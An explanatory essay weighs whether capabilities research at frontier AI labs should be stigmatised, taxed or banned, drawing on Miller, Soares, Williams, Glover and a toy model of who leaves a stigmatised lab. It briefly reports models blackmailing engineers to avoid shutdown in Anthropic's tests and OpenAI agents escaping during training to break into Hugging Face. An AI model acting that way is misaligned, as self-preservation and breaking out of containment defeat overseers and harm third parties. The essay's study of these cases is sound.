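# Should AI capabilities research be condemned or penalised? Social stigma, law and who is left at the labs

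## Capabilities research, safety research and the pressures that can be put on them

Capabilities research mainly makes AI systems able to do more, while safety research mainly aims to keep those systems under control and prevent them from causing serious harm. Much of both happens inside the frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Some people who think advanced AI could be catastrophic want the public to treat capabilities research as shameful, or want governments to tax it, expose it to lawsuits or ban it. Others, often just as worried, reply that shame mainly influences people who have a conscience, and that a lab will carry on after those people leave.

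### Telling the two apart

The clearest example of capabilities research is work on pretraining, the stage at which a lab builds the raw model. OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that most of the intelligence in modern AI comes from training a predictor on a very large body of data, and that other techniques mostly harness what this produces. Labs can measure the predictor's accuracy by its log-perplexity, which is the average negative logarithm of the probability it gives to each actual next word in text it was not trained on. Lower scores are better, and zero would mean perfect prediction. OpenAI has published the figure for 13 of its models. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) calculated for the evaluation group METR that it fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and has fallen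 by about 0.156 a year since. Anyone who helps to make it fall faster is doing capabilities research, even if they worry about the consequences.

One example of safety research addresses a problem that Anthropic reported in 2025. When testers placed models from several companies in fictional dilemmas, the models sometimes blackmailed engineers to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tried to train this behaviour out of Anthropic's model, Claude. The training was not meant to make Claude better at programming or chemistry. They first used some 10,000 transcripts in which the model refuses to misbehave in situations much like the test, but the rate of misbehaviour fell only from 22% to 15%. Transcripts in which the model also reasoned about its values brought the rate down to about 3%. Training on conversations in which a user has the ethical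 dilemma and Claude gives advice matched their best result with a twenty-eighth as much text, and the model also did better on a separate, broader audit.

Because one definition goes by effect and the other by aim, a single piece of work can satisfy both. The best-known example came from OpenAI's alignment team, which worked on getting models to do what people intend. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how the team hired 40 contractors to write example answers and rank the outputs of GPT-3, OpenAI's large language model of the time. The team trained a second model to predict those rankings, then adjusted GPT-3 to produce outputs that the second model scored highly, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). On tasks where the answer had to come from a supplied text, the adjusted models made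 things up about half as often as GPT-3 (21% against 41%). They also produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs when prompted to be respectful. The same work made the models much more useful as products. The contractors preferred the answers of an adjusted model with 1.3 billion parameters (the numbers set during training) to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion.

After OpenAI released ChatGPT, which also used reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in November 2022, people in the field began to ask whether the safety team had done harm. Christiano, who had led much of the early work, defended it in *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research* (2023). He argued that researchers can hardly study the harder failures until the basic fix is in place, and that somebody was going to put it in place anyway. His own "wild" guess was that his work at OpenAI sped up AI progress by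 a few tenths of a percent while it lasted, and brought powerful AI nearer by a few days. A critic replying under the post estimated that ChatGPT had led to about $10 billion of extra investment in capabilities, and attributed most of that effect to human feedback. Christiano answered that the public was bound to notice how good language models had become, probably by the release of GPT-4. Both estimates are guesses. The two disagree about replaceability, the degree to which a job would be done anyway if one person refused it, which no benchmark measures.

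In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) tested whether safety benchmarks measure something distinct from capabilities. They gave each of 26 chat models a single capabilities score based on twelve ability tests, then checked how closely the models' ranking on various safety tests followed their ranking on that score. For MT-Bench, a common test of how well a model satisfies human preferences, the correlation was 78.7%. Two ordinary capabilities tests correlate with each other at 67.5% on average, so by this measure the "alignment" test was as much a capabilities test as those are. A lab could therefore train a bigger model and advertise its higher safety score as progress on safety. The models are old now. The finding is also about tests, so it doesn't show that a researcher who works on human preferences speeds up capabilities.

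People in the field make opposing complaints about the blurred line between capabilities and safety research. *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve*, from the London AI safety company Conjecture, points out that money and prestige already favour capabilities work, and asks for a higher standard of proof from anyone who says such work is necessary for safety. The essay *I Would Have Solved Alignment* complains that almost anything can be described as speeding AI up, and that the fear of doing so is paralysing researchers who ought to be publishing. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) defines its subject as making AI "more trustworthy rather than merely more powerful", which leaves room for work that does both.

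Campaigners can't decide whom to condemn from job titles alone. A campaign that judges researchers by the effects of their work would condemn the RLHF team, while one that judges them by their aims would not. Both would condemn someone who scales up pretraining. A campaign that targets only such clear cases will make fewer mistakes, but it will also miss a lot of the work that accelerates AI capabilities.

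### Why some call it dangerous and others don't

Critics fear that labs are building systems that may become far more capable than people, without knowing how to align those systems' goals with people's. Some of the builders say the same. Marcus (2026), in *The Case for Boycotting Generative AI*, quotes Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, who puts the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade above 10% and adds that the company has no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. On this view, every advance in capabilities leaves less time to solve this problem. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that if development runs twice as fast, each generation of AI systems is available for safety work for half as long before the next one replaces it, and that competition draws people and computing power away from safety. People can also object without expecting extinction.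 Marcus thinks extinction unlikely, but he worries about engineered pathogens, wars that disinformation starts or escalates, and attacks on infrastructure.

Defenders of capabilities research start with its potential benefits. Bengio and colleagues, who complain that investment in capabilities keeps outpacing investment in safety, also expect the technology to raise growth and speed up science. The British government's AI Security Institute takes a similar view in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), which describes wide benefits and risk practices that have fallen behind. If the benefits include cures, delay also harms people, though nobody can identify them. Other defenders accept most of the danger but argue that somebody is going to build these systems, so the builders should be people who are afraid of them. Several of the frontier labs were founded on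 that reasoning.

### The pressures and whom they reach

Critics can put social and legal pressure on researchers. Social incentives are rewards and penalties that come from other people's opinions, such as praise, shame, friendship and exclusion. Legal incentives include fines, bans and protection for whistleblowers. Stigma is lasting social disapproval of people because of the work they do. Demonising goes further and treats everyone in that line of work as wicked, whereas criticism addresses what they do.

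| Pressure | What it involves | Whom it reaches |
|---|---|---|
| Private disapproval | A friend declines to be pleased about the new job | One person, if the friend's opinion counts with them |
| Public criticism by name | Articles, posts and open letters | A person, usually a senior one, or a company |
| Exclusion | Funders, conferences or later employers turn lab staff away | Individuals, including those still deciding whether to join |
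| Protest | Demonstrations outside an office | A company, and the staff who walk past |
| Boycott | Customers stop using or paying for a product | A company, through its revenue |
| Voluntary standards | Labs agree to common practices | The companies that choose to take part |
| Tax | A charge on, say, very large training runs | Every company within the country's reach |
| Liability | People who suffer harm can sue | The company at fault, and individuals where the statute names them |
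| Licensing | No training or release without permission | Companies above some threshold; individuals too, if they need licences as doctors do |
| Prohibition | A ban on some kind of system or research | The whole industry, in countries that enforce it |

*A growing youth movement wants people to delete ChatGPT* (Caswell, 2026) describes QuitGPT, a youth-led campaign that asks people to drop the chatbot and boycott OpenAI because of the company's power and plans. If those people switch to a rival's chatbot, the boycott hurts OpenAI but not the industry. Marcus wants a boycott of generative AI in general until the labs can show that their systems are reliable. He favours a boycott largely because he has given up on Washington. The AI Security Institute is at the mild end of the official options. It says that it is not trying to impose requirements on developers and would rather work out good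 practice with them.

The pressures at the top and bottom of the table differ, roughly, in whether they depend on the researcher's consent. Disapproval affects a researcher only if she cares what the people who disapprove think. A ban binds her whether she cares or not, and it also binds colleagues who have never thought about the question. However, a country's law stops applying at its border.

### How the worried and the builders came to mix

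In an August 2022 essay, also carried by the Astral Codex Ten Podcast (2022), the blogger Scott Alexander wrote that AI already worked as if oil companies and climate activists belonged to one "fossil fuel community". In that community, Shell would work on fossil fuel capabilities and Greenpeace on fossil fuel safety, everyone would go to the same parties, and now and then an activist would get bored and become a coal baron. People in the field still use the comparison.

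Shane Legg wrote his doctoral thesis on superintelligence before co-founding DeepMind. OpenAI's founders presented it as a way to keep AI from doing terrible damage, but by Alexander's account they probably started a race with DeepMind. Anthropic was founded by safety researchers who left OpenAI to set up a more careful lab, and much of its early money came from people who shared their fears. Researchers have also moved between labs. Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, was Christiano's manager at OpenAI and persuaded him to use real human feedback from the start. Amanda Askell and Jan Leike co-wrote both the 2022 OpenAI paper on human feedback and Anthropic's 2026 work on blackmail.

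Alexander understood why outsiders found the arrangement odd, but he advised keeping it. The companies paid for real safety teams and gave them the newest models to study. Safety researchers also had to recruit from among AI researchers, who might otherwise come to regard them as Texas oilmen regard environmentalists. His main objection was that stigma would most affect the labs most sensitive to criticism. AI Impacts' *Let's think about slowing down AI* summarises his argument: criticism would discourage the friendliest and most careful companies and let the reckless ones get there first. Alexander asked whether readers would rather OpenAI reached superintelligence in 2040 or Facebook in 2044. He said he had made the dates up, and conceded that the answer might change if they were 2030 and 2060. So even his argument depends on how many years of delay would make up for a less careful company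 getting there first.

Jeffrey Heninger, in AI Impacts' *The Broader Fossil Fuel Community*, thought that Alexander had missed the simplest explanation for why the two camps mix, which is that both want a technological utopia built with artificial general intelligence (AGI, a system that can do most cognitive work as well as people can). They differ mainly over how hard AGI will be to align. Most environmentalists, by contrast, do not want a future powered by oil at all. Heninger compares safety researchers to the minority who campaign for cleaner coal and pipelines that don't leak, and he would like to see more people who pursue long-term progress without assuming that AGI is inevitable. This seems right as a description, and it helps to explain why disapproval might affect capabilities researchers when it would not affect an oil executive, since the person disapproving may be a former colleague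 with the same hopes.

Alexander, writing three months before ChatGPT was released, thought the case for turning against the labs was "pretty slim". That case has more support now. The psychologist Geoffrey Miller has argued for stigmatising the work outright, and safety-minded staff resigned from labs in 2026. Yet lab staff and campaigners still work together. The contributors to the 2026 Singapore report include employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, as well as a member of ControlAI, which campaigns to prohibit superintelligence. The report compares its kind of cooperation to Boeing and Airbus sharing safety information while competing for orders.

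### The two positions

Those who favour condemnation argue that capabilities research puts everyone at risk without their consent, and that people should treat it like other work that endangers the public. They add that the labs need talent and legitimacy, and that people who disapprove can start withholding both today, while legislation takes years.

Opponents of stigma argue that it drives out or deters concerned researchers, meaning those who would make real sacrifices for safer AI, while indifferent ones stay. They call this a selection effect. Some of them would accept strict laws on companies but reject stigma against staff.

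A campaigner, funder, legislator or researcher who has to choose between them needs answers to these questions:

- How many people would leave the labs or stay away under a given pressure, and how many of those would be concerned researchers?
- Who would fill the empty places, and how quickly?
- Do concerned researchers inside a lab change what it builds or releases, or do they mostly make it more respectable?
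- Would the pressure slow the whole field, or move the lead to a company or country that takes less care?
- If criticism is worth making, should it fall on executives, on companies or on everyone who works there?
- Which laws would restrain the work without handing it to the people who worry least?

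## The case for condemning capabilities research outright

Geoffrey Miller's practical case for stigma began as a forecast. In 2023 the funder Open Philanthropy ran an essay contest on how likely it was that somebody would develop AGI by 2043. Miller complained that forecasters treat this as a question of technical difficulty and assume that talent and money will keep arriving. If the public came to see AI as evil, he argued, the field could lose both, which might slow it more than a formal moratorium would. He took no position in the essay on whether such a backlash would be good, but by 2025 he supported one. In an online discussion he urged people who fear AI to call its builders evil and ostracise them, then offer them a way back if they blew the whistle on their employers.

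### Miller's four chokepoints

Miller expected the backlash to start with problems that have little to do with extinction: lost jobs, sexual uses of AI such as deepfake pornography, and violence by people who hijack AI systems. The public has learned to fear artificial minds from two centuries of fiction since *Frankenstein*, so he thought a few vivid failures might be enough to set it off. Public anger would then cut the field off from talent, funding, suppliers and government tolerance.

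Miller first argues that stigma would drive talent away from the labs. Once the public sees a career as evil, he wrote, the people in it become undateable and their parents disown them. AI researchers would take this badly because they are used to being admired, and they could easily move to well-paid work in computer games or cybersecurity. So far, though, pay has drawn people towards the labs. OpenAI's 110 employees in London received £87 million in salaries and £168 million in shares in 2025, according to IT之家's *OpenAI伦敦分部去年人均薪酬超230万英镑，堪比英超球星* (2026), a Chinese summary of Guardian reporting. That is an average of about £2.3 million each, up from £1.1 million a year earlier and 58 times the median full-time income in Britain.

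Ordinary competition explains very high pay better than stigma does, although stigma could in principle contribute, since employers have to pay extra to fill jobs that people are ashamed of. The Chinese commentator 宁 (2026), in *AI 人才的天价年薪，定价权握在买方账本手里*, argues that companies set these salaries by what they would lose if a rival got the person. One example is Meta's reported signing offers of up to $100 million in 2025, a figure that Meta disputes. Miller has since conceded part of the point, complaining that the labs pay people enough to ignore their qualms.

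Reputation seems to matter somewhat in hiring. Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* that Anthropic asks job candidates a blunt question about money because its chief executive, Dario Amodei, worries that people are joining for the wrong reasons. Amodei also asks new hires to tell rival companies why they turned them down, and says that after five such conversations "the other company gets really sick of it" (Fore, 2026, *Anthropic CEO asks new hires to tell rival companies why they turned them down*). But a researcher who rejects one frontier lab for another still works at a frontier lab, and Miller needs people to leave the field.

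He also mentions that fields which have been under attack for decades, such as behaviour genetics, have ended up with researchers selected for orneriness and disagreeableness. He meant this as a contrast with AI researchers, who have no such defences, but opponents of stigma fear that it would leave the labs with much the same kind of people.

Miller expected ethical investment funds to drop AI, followed by rich families who plan for their grandchildren. The stigma would spread from a lab to any large corporation that owned it, and the share price would fall. On 19 November 2026 Anthropic made the biggest stock market debut on record. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company had by then fallen out with much of the safety movement that helped to create it. ABC News' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026) puts its value at about $1.75 trillion at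 the end of the first day, despite growing public unease about the technology. The offering and a private placement together raised about $119.5 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic's IPO and Private Placement Generate $119.5 Billion* (2026). The offer price implied a lower valuation than the $2 trillion once expected, and OpenAI has cut its private target to $1.25 trillion, but fears of an AI bubble explain these lower valuations at least as well as stigma does.

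The order of events also fits poorly with Miller's mechanism. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped during training and broke into an unrelated website, Hugging Face, which is close to the kind of vivid failure he had in mind. A few months later, investors bought Anthropic's shares on a record scale. Although the failure was OpenAI's, Miller had expected the disgrace to spread across the whole industry.

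Miller also pictured chipmakers, cloud companies, banks and caterers refusing the labs' business, and landlords refusing to rent to lab staff. Spending plans and rents suggest that this isn't happening. 宁 reports that the four largest cloud companies plan to spend more than $700 billion on data centres and chips in 2026, over 70% more than the year before. Average rent for a one-bedroom flat in San Francisco has risen by more than 25% in a year, to $4,400 a month, and IT之家 notes that owners near the OpenAI and Anthropic offices have benefited especially.

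The last chokepoint is government. Miller thinks legislators seldom agree to restrict something until the public already finds it shameful, and he gives chemical weapons and human cloning as precedents. Once the stigma existed, prosecutors could charge AGI developers with existing offences such as reckless endangerment. Ordinary people would report developers they knew about, which would make a ban far easier to enforce. A treaty would need the same disgust in China as in the United States, and there is little sign of that. According to 智能涌现's *从实习生日薪5000，到上亿年薪，AI人才争夺陷入疯狂*, a report on Chinese AI hiring, companies pay some doctoral interns 5,000 yuan (about $700) a day. One researcher in the report says ordinary colleagues now regard 2 million yuan a year as the minimum, double the figure a year ago.

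None of the four has closed, which counts against Miller's forecast, although he gave it until 2043. It is much weaker evidence against his conditional claim that AI research would shrink if people despised it as they despise arms dealing, because no AI industry has yet faced that much stigma. A campaigner who relies on Miller's argument has to create the stigma first, against employers who can double pay in a year.

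### Condemning the work because it is wrong

Some people would condemn capabilities research even if that did not slow it down. They argue that the work carries some chance of killing a very large number of people, who have not agreed to this and mostly have no say in it. They also hold that exposing people to a serious risk of death without their agreement is wrong unless something comparably important is at stake. If they are right, the work is wrong, and anyone who believes that but stays polite about it gives a false impression of what they think.

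Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that warns about superintelligence, made an early and fairly mild version of this case in *Request: stop advancing AI capabilities* (2023). He called pushing the frontier "highly anti-social" and asked those doing it deliberately, for its own sake, to stop. He thinks that it is imperative to build AGI eventually, but that building it before anyone understands these systems would kill everybody. He exempted people whose alignment research advances capabilities as a regrettable side effect.

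One reader replied that holding AI back is the anti-social choice, since it prolongs misery that a powerful technology could end. This objection is stronger than it looks, because patients who would have lived if a cure had come sooner did not consent to the delay either. Consent alone therefore can't settle the matter, and much depends on the size of the risk. With 8.2 billion people alive, a 10% chance of extinction amounts to 820 million expected deaths, and it is hard to think of any benefit that would justify that risk just to arrive a few years early. A one-in-a-million chance amounts to 8,200 expected deaths, which a modest medical advance could outweigh. Most capabilities researchers would accept the moral principle, but they usually dispute the probability or whether their own work changes it.

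The appeal to honesty is stronger. In MIRI's *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* (2025), Soares argues that people who privately fear extinction do harm by asking in public for something feeble. He writes that "people can often tell when you're being fishy". His example is SB 1047, a California bill that, as he describes it, more or less required AI companies to file annual safety reports. Soares had advised its drafters to be explicit about extinction and to ask for strong rules. The legislature weakened the bill before passing it, and the governor vetoed it. Soares thinks politicians understandably took it for an attempt to capture an ordinary young industry, since people who really believed everyone was going to die would hardly ask for paperwork.

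One of the drafters drew the opposite lesson, that a slightly weaker bill would have passed. Soares admits that the episode fits both readings. His better evidence is the reception of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the blunt book he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. They asked roughly seven national security professionals to endorse it. Five gave strong praise, one gave a qualified statement and one had no time. But most elected officials and most people who work in AI declined to comment, and the members of Congress who praised the book in private would not do so publicly. The drafter was impressed by the endorsements but pointed out that candour working in 2025 doesn't show that it would have worked in 2023.

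Miller goes further than Soares. He thinks that people who say AI may kill everyone's children, but decline to denounce those building it, look as though they don't believe their own warning. He has a point, since audiences judge how serious a danger is partly by how the person warning of it behaves. But honesty obliges people to say only what they believe. Someone who believes the work is indefensible should say so, but they may not believe that every engineer doing it is wicked. Soares himself says that he uses "cowardice" to describe the content of what people say, not their tone, and he warns that apparent arrogance can cause a backlash.

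### If I refuse, someone worse will do it

An old defence of harmful work is that refusing it achieves nothing. In *A Critique of Utilitarianism*, Bernard Williams describes a case that philosophers still argue about. George has just finished a doctorate in chemistry and can't find a job. His health is poor, his wife has to work, and the strain is damaging their small children. An older chemist offers to get him a decently paid post in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological weapons. George says he can't accept because he opposes such weapons. The older chemist replies that he isn't keen on them either, but that the laboratory will carry on whatever George does. If George refuses, he says, the job will certainly go to a contemporary without such scruples, who is likely to push the research harder.

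Utilitarians hold that the right act is the one with the best overall consequences, so they conclude that George should take the job. His family would be better off and the weapons would arrive more slowly. Williams objects less to the answer than to how easily utilitarians reach it. He thinks they leave out the idea that each of us is specially responsible for what we ourselves do. Pomona College's *Utilitarianism and Integrity* (2021) calls the utilitarian alternative "negative responsibility", under which George is responsible for his rival's actions as well as his own. Williams also thinks the verdict makes integrity meaningless. George's opposition to these weapons is part of who he is, but utilitarians ask him to treat it as an unpleasant feeling to weigh against the salary.

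Williams gives campaigners a reason to go on holding a researcher responsible for work that somebody else would have done anyway, but he doesn't show that her refusal makes anyone safer. If the older chemist is right about the rival, George keeps his integrity by refusing the job, but the rival develops the weapons sooner than George would have.

Jonathan Glover (1975), in *It makes no difference whether or not I do it*, accepts that consequences decide what we ought to do, but still thinks the weapons scientist's excuse that someone else would take the job is usually a bad one. He rejects the common retort "what if everyone did that?", because if everyone took only weapons jobs that an equally able person would otherwise take, the result would be the same. He looks instead at the side effects of taking the job. The scientist could have done something useful with those years, whereas the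 other applicants may not be looking for useful work. Accepting the job also makes weapons research a little more respectable among colleagues who value the scientist's opinion, while refusing on principle makes it a little less respectable and lets the scientist campaign against it without looking like a hypocrite. Taking the job and quietly working slowly is not easy either, because a person who lies at work all day may find it hard to be honest elsewhere.

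Glover concedes that these effects won't always be enough. If the scientist is obscure, has a large family and has no other prospects, he should perhaps take the job, and George is very nearly in that situation. Glover has little patience with refusing whatever the consequences. He retells a story from *The Brothers Karamazov* in which an angel is pulling a wicked old woman out of a lake of fire with an onion, the one thing she ever gave away. Other sinners catch hold of her, she kicks them off because it is *her* onion, and it breaks. He thinks people who keep their own hands clean when others suffer for it are doing something similar. He adds that we can admire such people and still think they chose wrongly.

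Much of what makes George's case hard is missing at a frontier lab. By Miller's account, OpenAI's London researchers have plenty of other well-paid work available, so quitting would not leave them poor. Williams doubted that George's choice would influence anybody, because hardly anyone would hear of it, but a well-known AI researcher who resigns on principle can expect newspaper coverage. The only part of the older chemist's argument that carries over is that a keener rival would take the job.

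### How replaceable a researcher is

Another excuse is that one person's contribution is too small to matter. Glover answers it with a story about a hundred bandits who raid a village where a hundred people are eating lunch. Each bandit takes one villager's plate of a hundred beans. The next week they have scruples, so each takes a single bean from every plate instead. No villager can notice the loss of one bean, so each bandit goes home thinking that he has harmed nobody, but the villagers are as hungry as they were the week before. Glover concludes that when many small acts add up to a harm, each person is responsible for a fraction of it.

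Suppose, for illustration, that 10,000 capabilities researchers together raise the chance of extinction by one percentage point. That is 82 million expected deaths, or 8,200 per researcher. Glover's principle answers the excuse that one person's contribution is too small to matter, but it doesn't answer the argument about replacement. If someone else would have done identical work in a researcher's place, the total would be the same without her.

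William MacAskill (2014), in *Replaceability, career choice, and making a difference*, defended some morally controversial careers on the grounds that someone else would otherwise do the job. If somebody is going to take the Wall Street job anyway, he argued, it had better be a person who will give away much of the salary. A critic writing for the Oxford Uehiro Centre replied that the people who packaged mortgages into securities before the financial crisis could not have undone the damage with everything they ever earned. *‘Replaceability’ isn’t as important as you might think (or we’ve suggested)* (2015), from 80,000 Hours, the careers charity MacAskill co-founded, warned readers against using the argument to ignore direct harm. The argument shows that a person's real effect in a job is smaller than it appears, but not that it is zero.

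The harm a person adds by taking a job is the harm she does in it, minus the harm a substitute would have done multiplied by the chance that there would have been one. If that chance is 90% and the substitute is just as good at the job, she still adds a tenth of the harm, which is a lot when the harm is very large. George is an extreme case because Williams stipulates that the replacement is certain and also worse, and taking the job does good only under those conditions.

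宁 cites figures showing that Meta hired 778 research scientists in a year and lost 785. If labs fill vacancies largely by poaching from each other, the job of a researcher who leaves the field may be filled within weeks, but the industry stays one person short until someone new enters it. The most senior people may have almost no substitutes. A headhunter quoted by 智能涌现 thinks that about 200 people in all of China could lead a large pretraining project, and the companies bidding for them are paying for unwritten knowledge of what works. The argument that someone else will do the work is therefore much stronger for routine engineering posts than for these senior roles.

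The older chemist also argues that the substitute will be less careful, which is harder to check. This may well be true when concerned researchers leave jobs that gave them some say over what the lab released. In jobs without that say, how careful the person is makes little difference.

### When everyone is the exception

A norm against capabilities research would be useless if everyone who broke it had a special reason. Soares accepted that some people who want to do capabilities research would persuade themselves that it was relevant to alignment. But he wrote that plenty of others push the frontier openly and for its own sake, and that it was worth asking them to stop. One reader replied that the request was pointless because nobody who read it would see themselves as the villain. They would all believe they pushed the frontier only occasionally and with regret. A second reader pointed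 out that many people think faster progress is good, and that they might read the post too. Another, who couldn't find a safety job, asked whether building web pages at OpenAI counted. Someone advised him to work on applications of existing AI, but not at a company advancing the frontier.

The history of the labs supports the pessimists here. The founders of OpenAI and Anthropic each set out to be more careful than the existing builders, and they could say what the older chemist said to George, that the work would go ahead anyway in worse hands. But George was filling a vacancy in an existing laboratory. Whatever good the founders have done, they didn't just take the place of someone worse, because they set up new laboratories that then hired thousands of people and competed with the old ones.

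Glover anticipated this difficulty. Most people don't reason subtly and tend to favour themselves, so a moral code with exceptions for those who would do a harmful job less harmfully might be disastrous if everyone adopted it. He answered that a person can consistently follow such a code in secret, as long as the occasions for it are rare. That may work for a lone chemist, but it doesn't help a campaigner, who has to announce the rule to people whose £2 million a year depends on whether they qualify for the exception.

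Glover also has an argument that favours a strict norm. Some acts matter because other people watch how many are doing them, as when voters desert a small party because others already have. He calls these effects spirals. If refusals to do capabilities research became common enough to make the next refusal easier, each exception would do harm beyond that of the work itself. Glover admits that nobody can say in advance where a spiral starts, and the hiring figures suggest that this one hasn't started. Exceptions also raise a question of fairness. Glover sees no unfairness in sitting out a shared effort when this makes nobody else's part harder. But Pomona College's *Making No Difference* (2021) points out that people who care about fairness think it bad in itself to leave the sacrifice to others. A researcher who gives up a fortune and watches a colleague take her place would probably agree.

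A strict norm also condemns people who would have done the job more safely than their replacements. It is still worth having if most people who claim to be exceptions are wrong about themselves. Given current salaries, that seems likely for ordinary capabilities jobs, but much less certain for the few jobs with a say in what a lab builds or releases.

Soares's readers also asked what good a request could do "given that China exists". This objection is about which country ends up ahead. It has little to do with replacement, because a researcher who resigns in San Francisco isn't replaced by one in Beijing, and American progress slows by whatever she would have added. The objection has force for someone who thinks a Chinese lead would be more dangerous than an American one, but almost none for Soares, who expects everyone to die whichever country gets there first.

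## Working out who leaves and who stays when the work is condemned

Disapproval hurts most when it comes from people whose values we share. If campaigners make jobs at frontier labs shameful, a researcher who already worries that AI could kill people will feel accused of something she half believes she is guilty of. A colleague who thinks such worries are science fiction will mostly be annoyed, so the worried researcher has a much stronger reason to resign. Opponents of stigma fear this selection effect, and economists have studied it in laboratory experiments on who accepts immoral work.

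Miller sees disagreeable, thick-skinned people in long-attacked fields such as behaviour genetics, but he also credits them with courage and emotional stability, which could be useful in a lab. Someone who doesn't care what strangers think of him may be willing to tell his boss that a model isn't ready. Thick-skinned staff aren't necessarily reckless, and campaigners should worry about labs losing people who care about safety, whatever their temperament.

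Harsher stigma probably makes the departures less lopsided. A few critical articles will mainly trouble the people who find them convincing. The complete ostracism that Miller imagines would also drive out people who reject the criticism, because they too need friends and somewhere to live. If so, mild disapproval is the most selective form of stigma, and also the easiest for campaigners to produce.

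### A lab with 1,000 researchers

In an example with invented figures, a lab has 1,000 researchers, of whom 300 are concerned, meaning they would make a real sacrifice to make AI safer. Stigma drives out 40% of the concerned researchers and 5% of the other 700, so the lab loses 120 + 35 = 155 people. Of the 845 who stay, 180 are concerned, so the concerned share falls from 30% to 21.3%. If the lab then fills all 155 vacancies from a pool of applicants, 10% of whom are concerned, the share ends at about 19.6%.

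Whether this makes the lab more dangerous depends on how much the departures slow it down. A simple formula puts the two effects together:

risk = v(1 − es)

Here v is the speed of research, which starts at 1, s is the concerned share of the staff, and e is the fraction by which a fully concerned staff would cut the risk. If e is 0.5, a lab staffed entirely by concerned researchers would be half as dangerous as an equally fast lab with none. The result is an index for comparing situations, not the probability of a disaster.

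With e at 0.5, the risk before the campaign is 1 × (1 − 0.5 × 0.3) = 0.85. Suppose the posts stay empty and speed follows headcount, so that v drops to 0.845. The risk is then 0.845 × (1 − 0.5 × 0.213), or about 0.755. The campaign has driven out many of the people who were making the lab safer, but the risk has still fallen by 11% because the lab is doing less research. Now suppose the lab refills every post and works as fast as before. The risk becomes 1 × (1 − 0.5 × 0.1955), or about 0.90, which is 6% higher than before the campaign.

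Partial refilling gives results in between. If speed rises with headcount, each new hire adds a little to the risk, which is back to 0.85 once the lab has filled 100 of the 155 posts. The campaign therefore lowers the risk only if more than 55 posts stay empty.

### How much slower the lab has to become

The same formula gives the slowdown at which a campaign breaks even. Call the concerned share s₀ before the campaign and s₁ after it. Speed starts at 1, so the risk is 1 − es₀ before and v(1 − es₁) after. These are equal when

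v = (1 − es₀)/(1 − es₁)

and any speed below that leaves the lab less dangerous than it was. For the lab that refills its posts, the break-even speed is 0.85/0.902, or about 0.94, which is a slowdown of about 6%. If e is 0.9, concerned staff were doing more good, so the lab has to slow down more to make up for losing them. The break-even speed is then 0.73/0.824, a slowdown of about 11%.

A 6% slowdown means a year's research takes about three weeks longer. Losing 155 people and training their replacements could easily cause that for a few months. But to offset the drop in the share of concerned staff, the slowdown would have to last as long as the drop does. Once the replacements worked as fast as the people who left, the lab would be back at full speed with a less careful staff.

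The formula makes some strong assumptions. It assumes that halving the speed halves the risk, which is too generous unless safety researchers and legislators use the extra time well. It treats all concerned researchers as interchangeable, although a person who can hold up a release matters more than a junior engineer who can't. It also leaves out competitors. *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (Conitzer, 2026) treats the decision to let AI systems start designing their own successors as a game in which another party faces the same choice. Similarly, a campaign against one lab could make that lab slower and less dangerous while a more reckless rival overtakes it.

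### If concerned staff make no difference, or make things worse

The selection objection holds only if e is greater than zero. If e is zero, the formula reduces to risk = v, so the mix of people who leave makes no difference. The worst a campaign can do in that case is fail to slow the lab down.

Some critics of the labs go further and think e is negative. In their view, a concerned researcher is usually a talented engineer who makes the lab faster, and her reputation makes it more respectable. Idealistic graduates see that she works there and apply. Legislators see a well-regarded safety team and decide they can put off strict rules. On this view, a lab that loses its concerned staff becomes less dangerous even if it replaces them all within a month.

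| What happens to the invented lab | Speed | Concerned share | Risk if e = 0.9 | Risk if e = 0.5 | Risk if e = 0 | Risk if e = −0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No campaign | 1 | 30% | 0.730 | 0.850 | 1.000 | 1.150 |
| Posts stay empty and speed follows headcount | 0.845 | 21.3% | 0.683 | 0.755 | 0.845 | 0.935 |
| Lab refills the posts and keeps its speed | 1 | 19.6% | 0.824 | 0.902 | 1.000 | 1.098 |
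| Posts stay empty but speed doesn't change | 1 | 21.3% | 0.808 | 0.893 | 1.000 | 1.107 |

In the two columns where e is positive, the campaign lowers the risk only if it slows the lab. In the last column, it lowers the risk in every case.

People who think e is positive argue that concerned staff can see what the lab is building and warn outsiders if it does something reckless. Capabilities researchers who eat lunch with them may take the danger more seriously than they would if they talked only to each other. Concerned staff would also already be there if management became more willing to listen. These are good reasons to think e is above zero for some people in some jobs, but we can't tell from them how large it is. It may well be positive for a safety researcher who helps decide what the lab releases and negative for a worried engineer who spends her days speeding up pretraining.

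Arguments about stigma are often arguments about e. Two campaigners could agree on how many people would resign and who would replace them, and still disagree about whether to condemn the work, because one thinks concerned staff restrain a lab and the other thinks they only improve its image.

### How many researchers are concerned

Surveys differ widely on how worried AI researchers are about existential risk. In 2024, AI Impacts surveyed 1,580 researchers who had presented papers at large AI conferences. *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) reports that more than half of them saw at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of power, and that 72% wanted safety research to have a higher priority. For *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) asked 4,260 researchers in the summer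 of 2024 to name the one thing about AI that worried them most. Only 3% named existential risk and 4% named alignment and control, while more named malicious use (11%), misuse (10%), misinformation (9%) or jobs (7%). In the same survey, 9% thought that the risks of AI outweighed the benefits.

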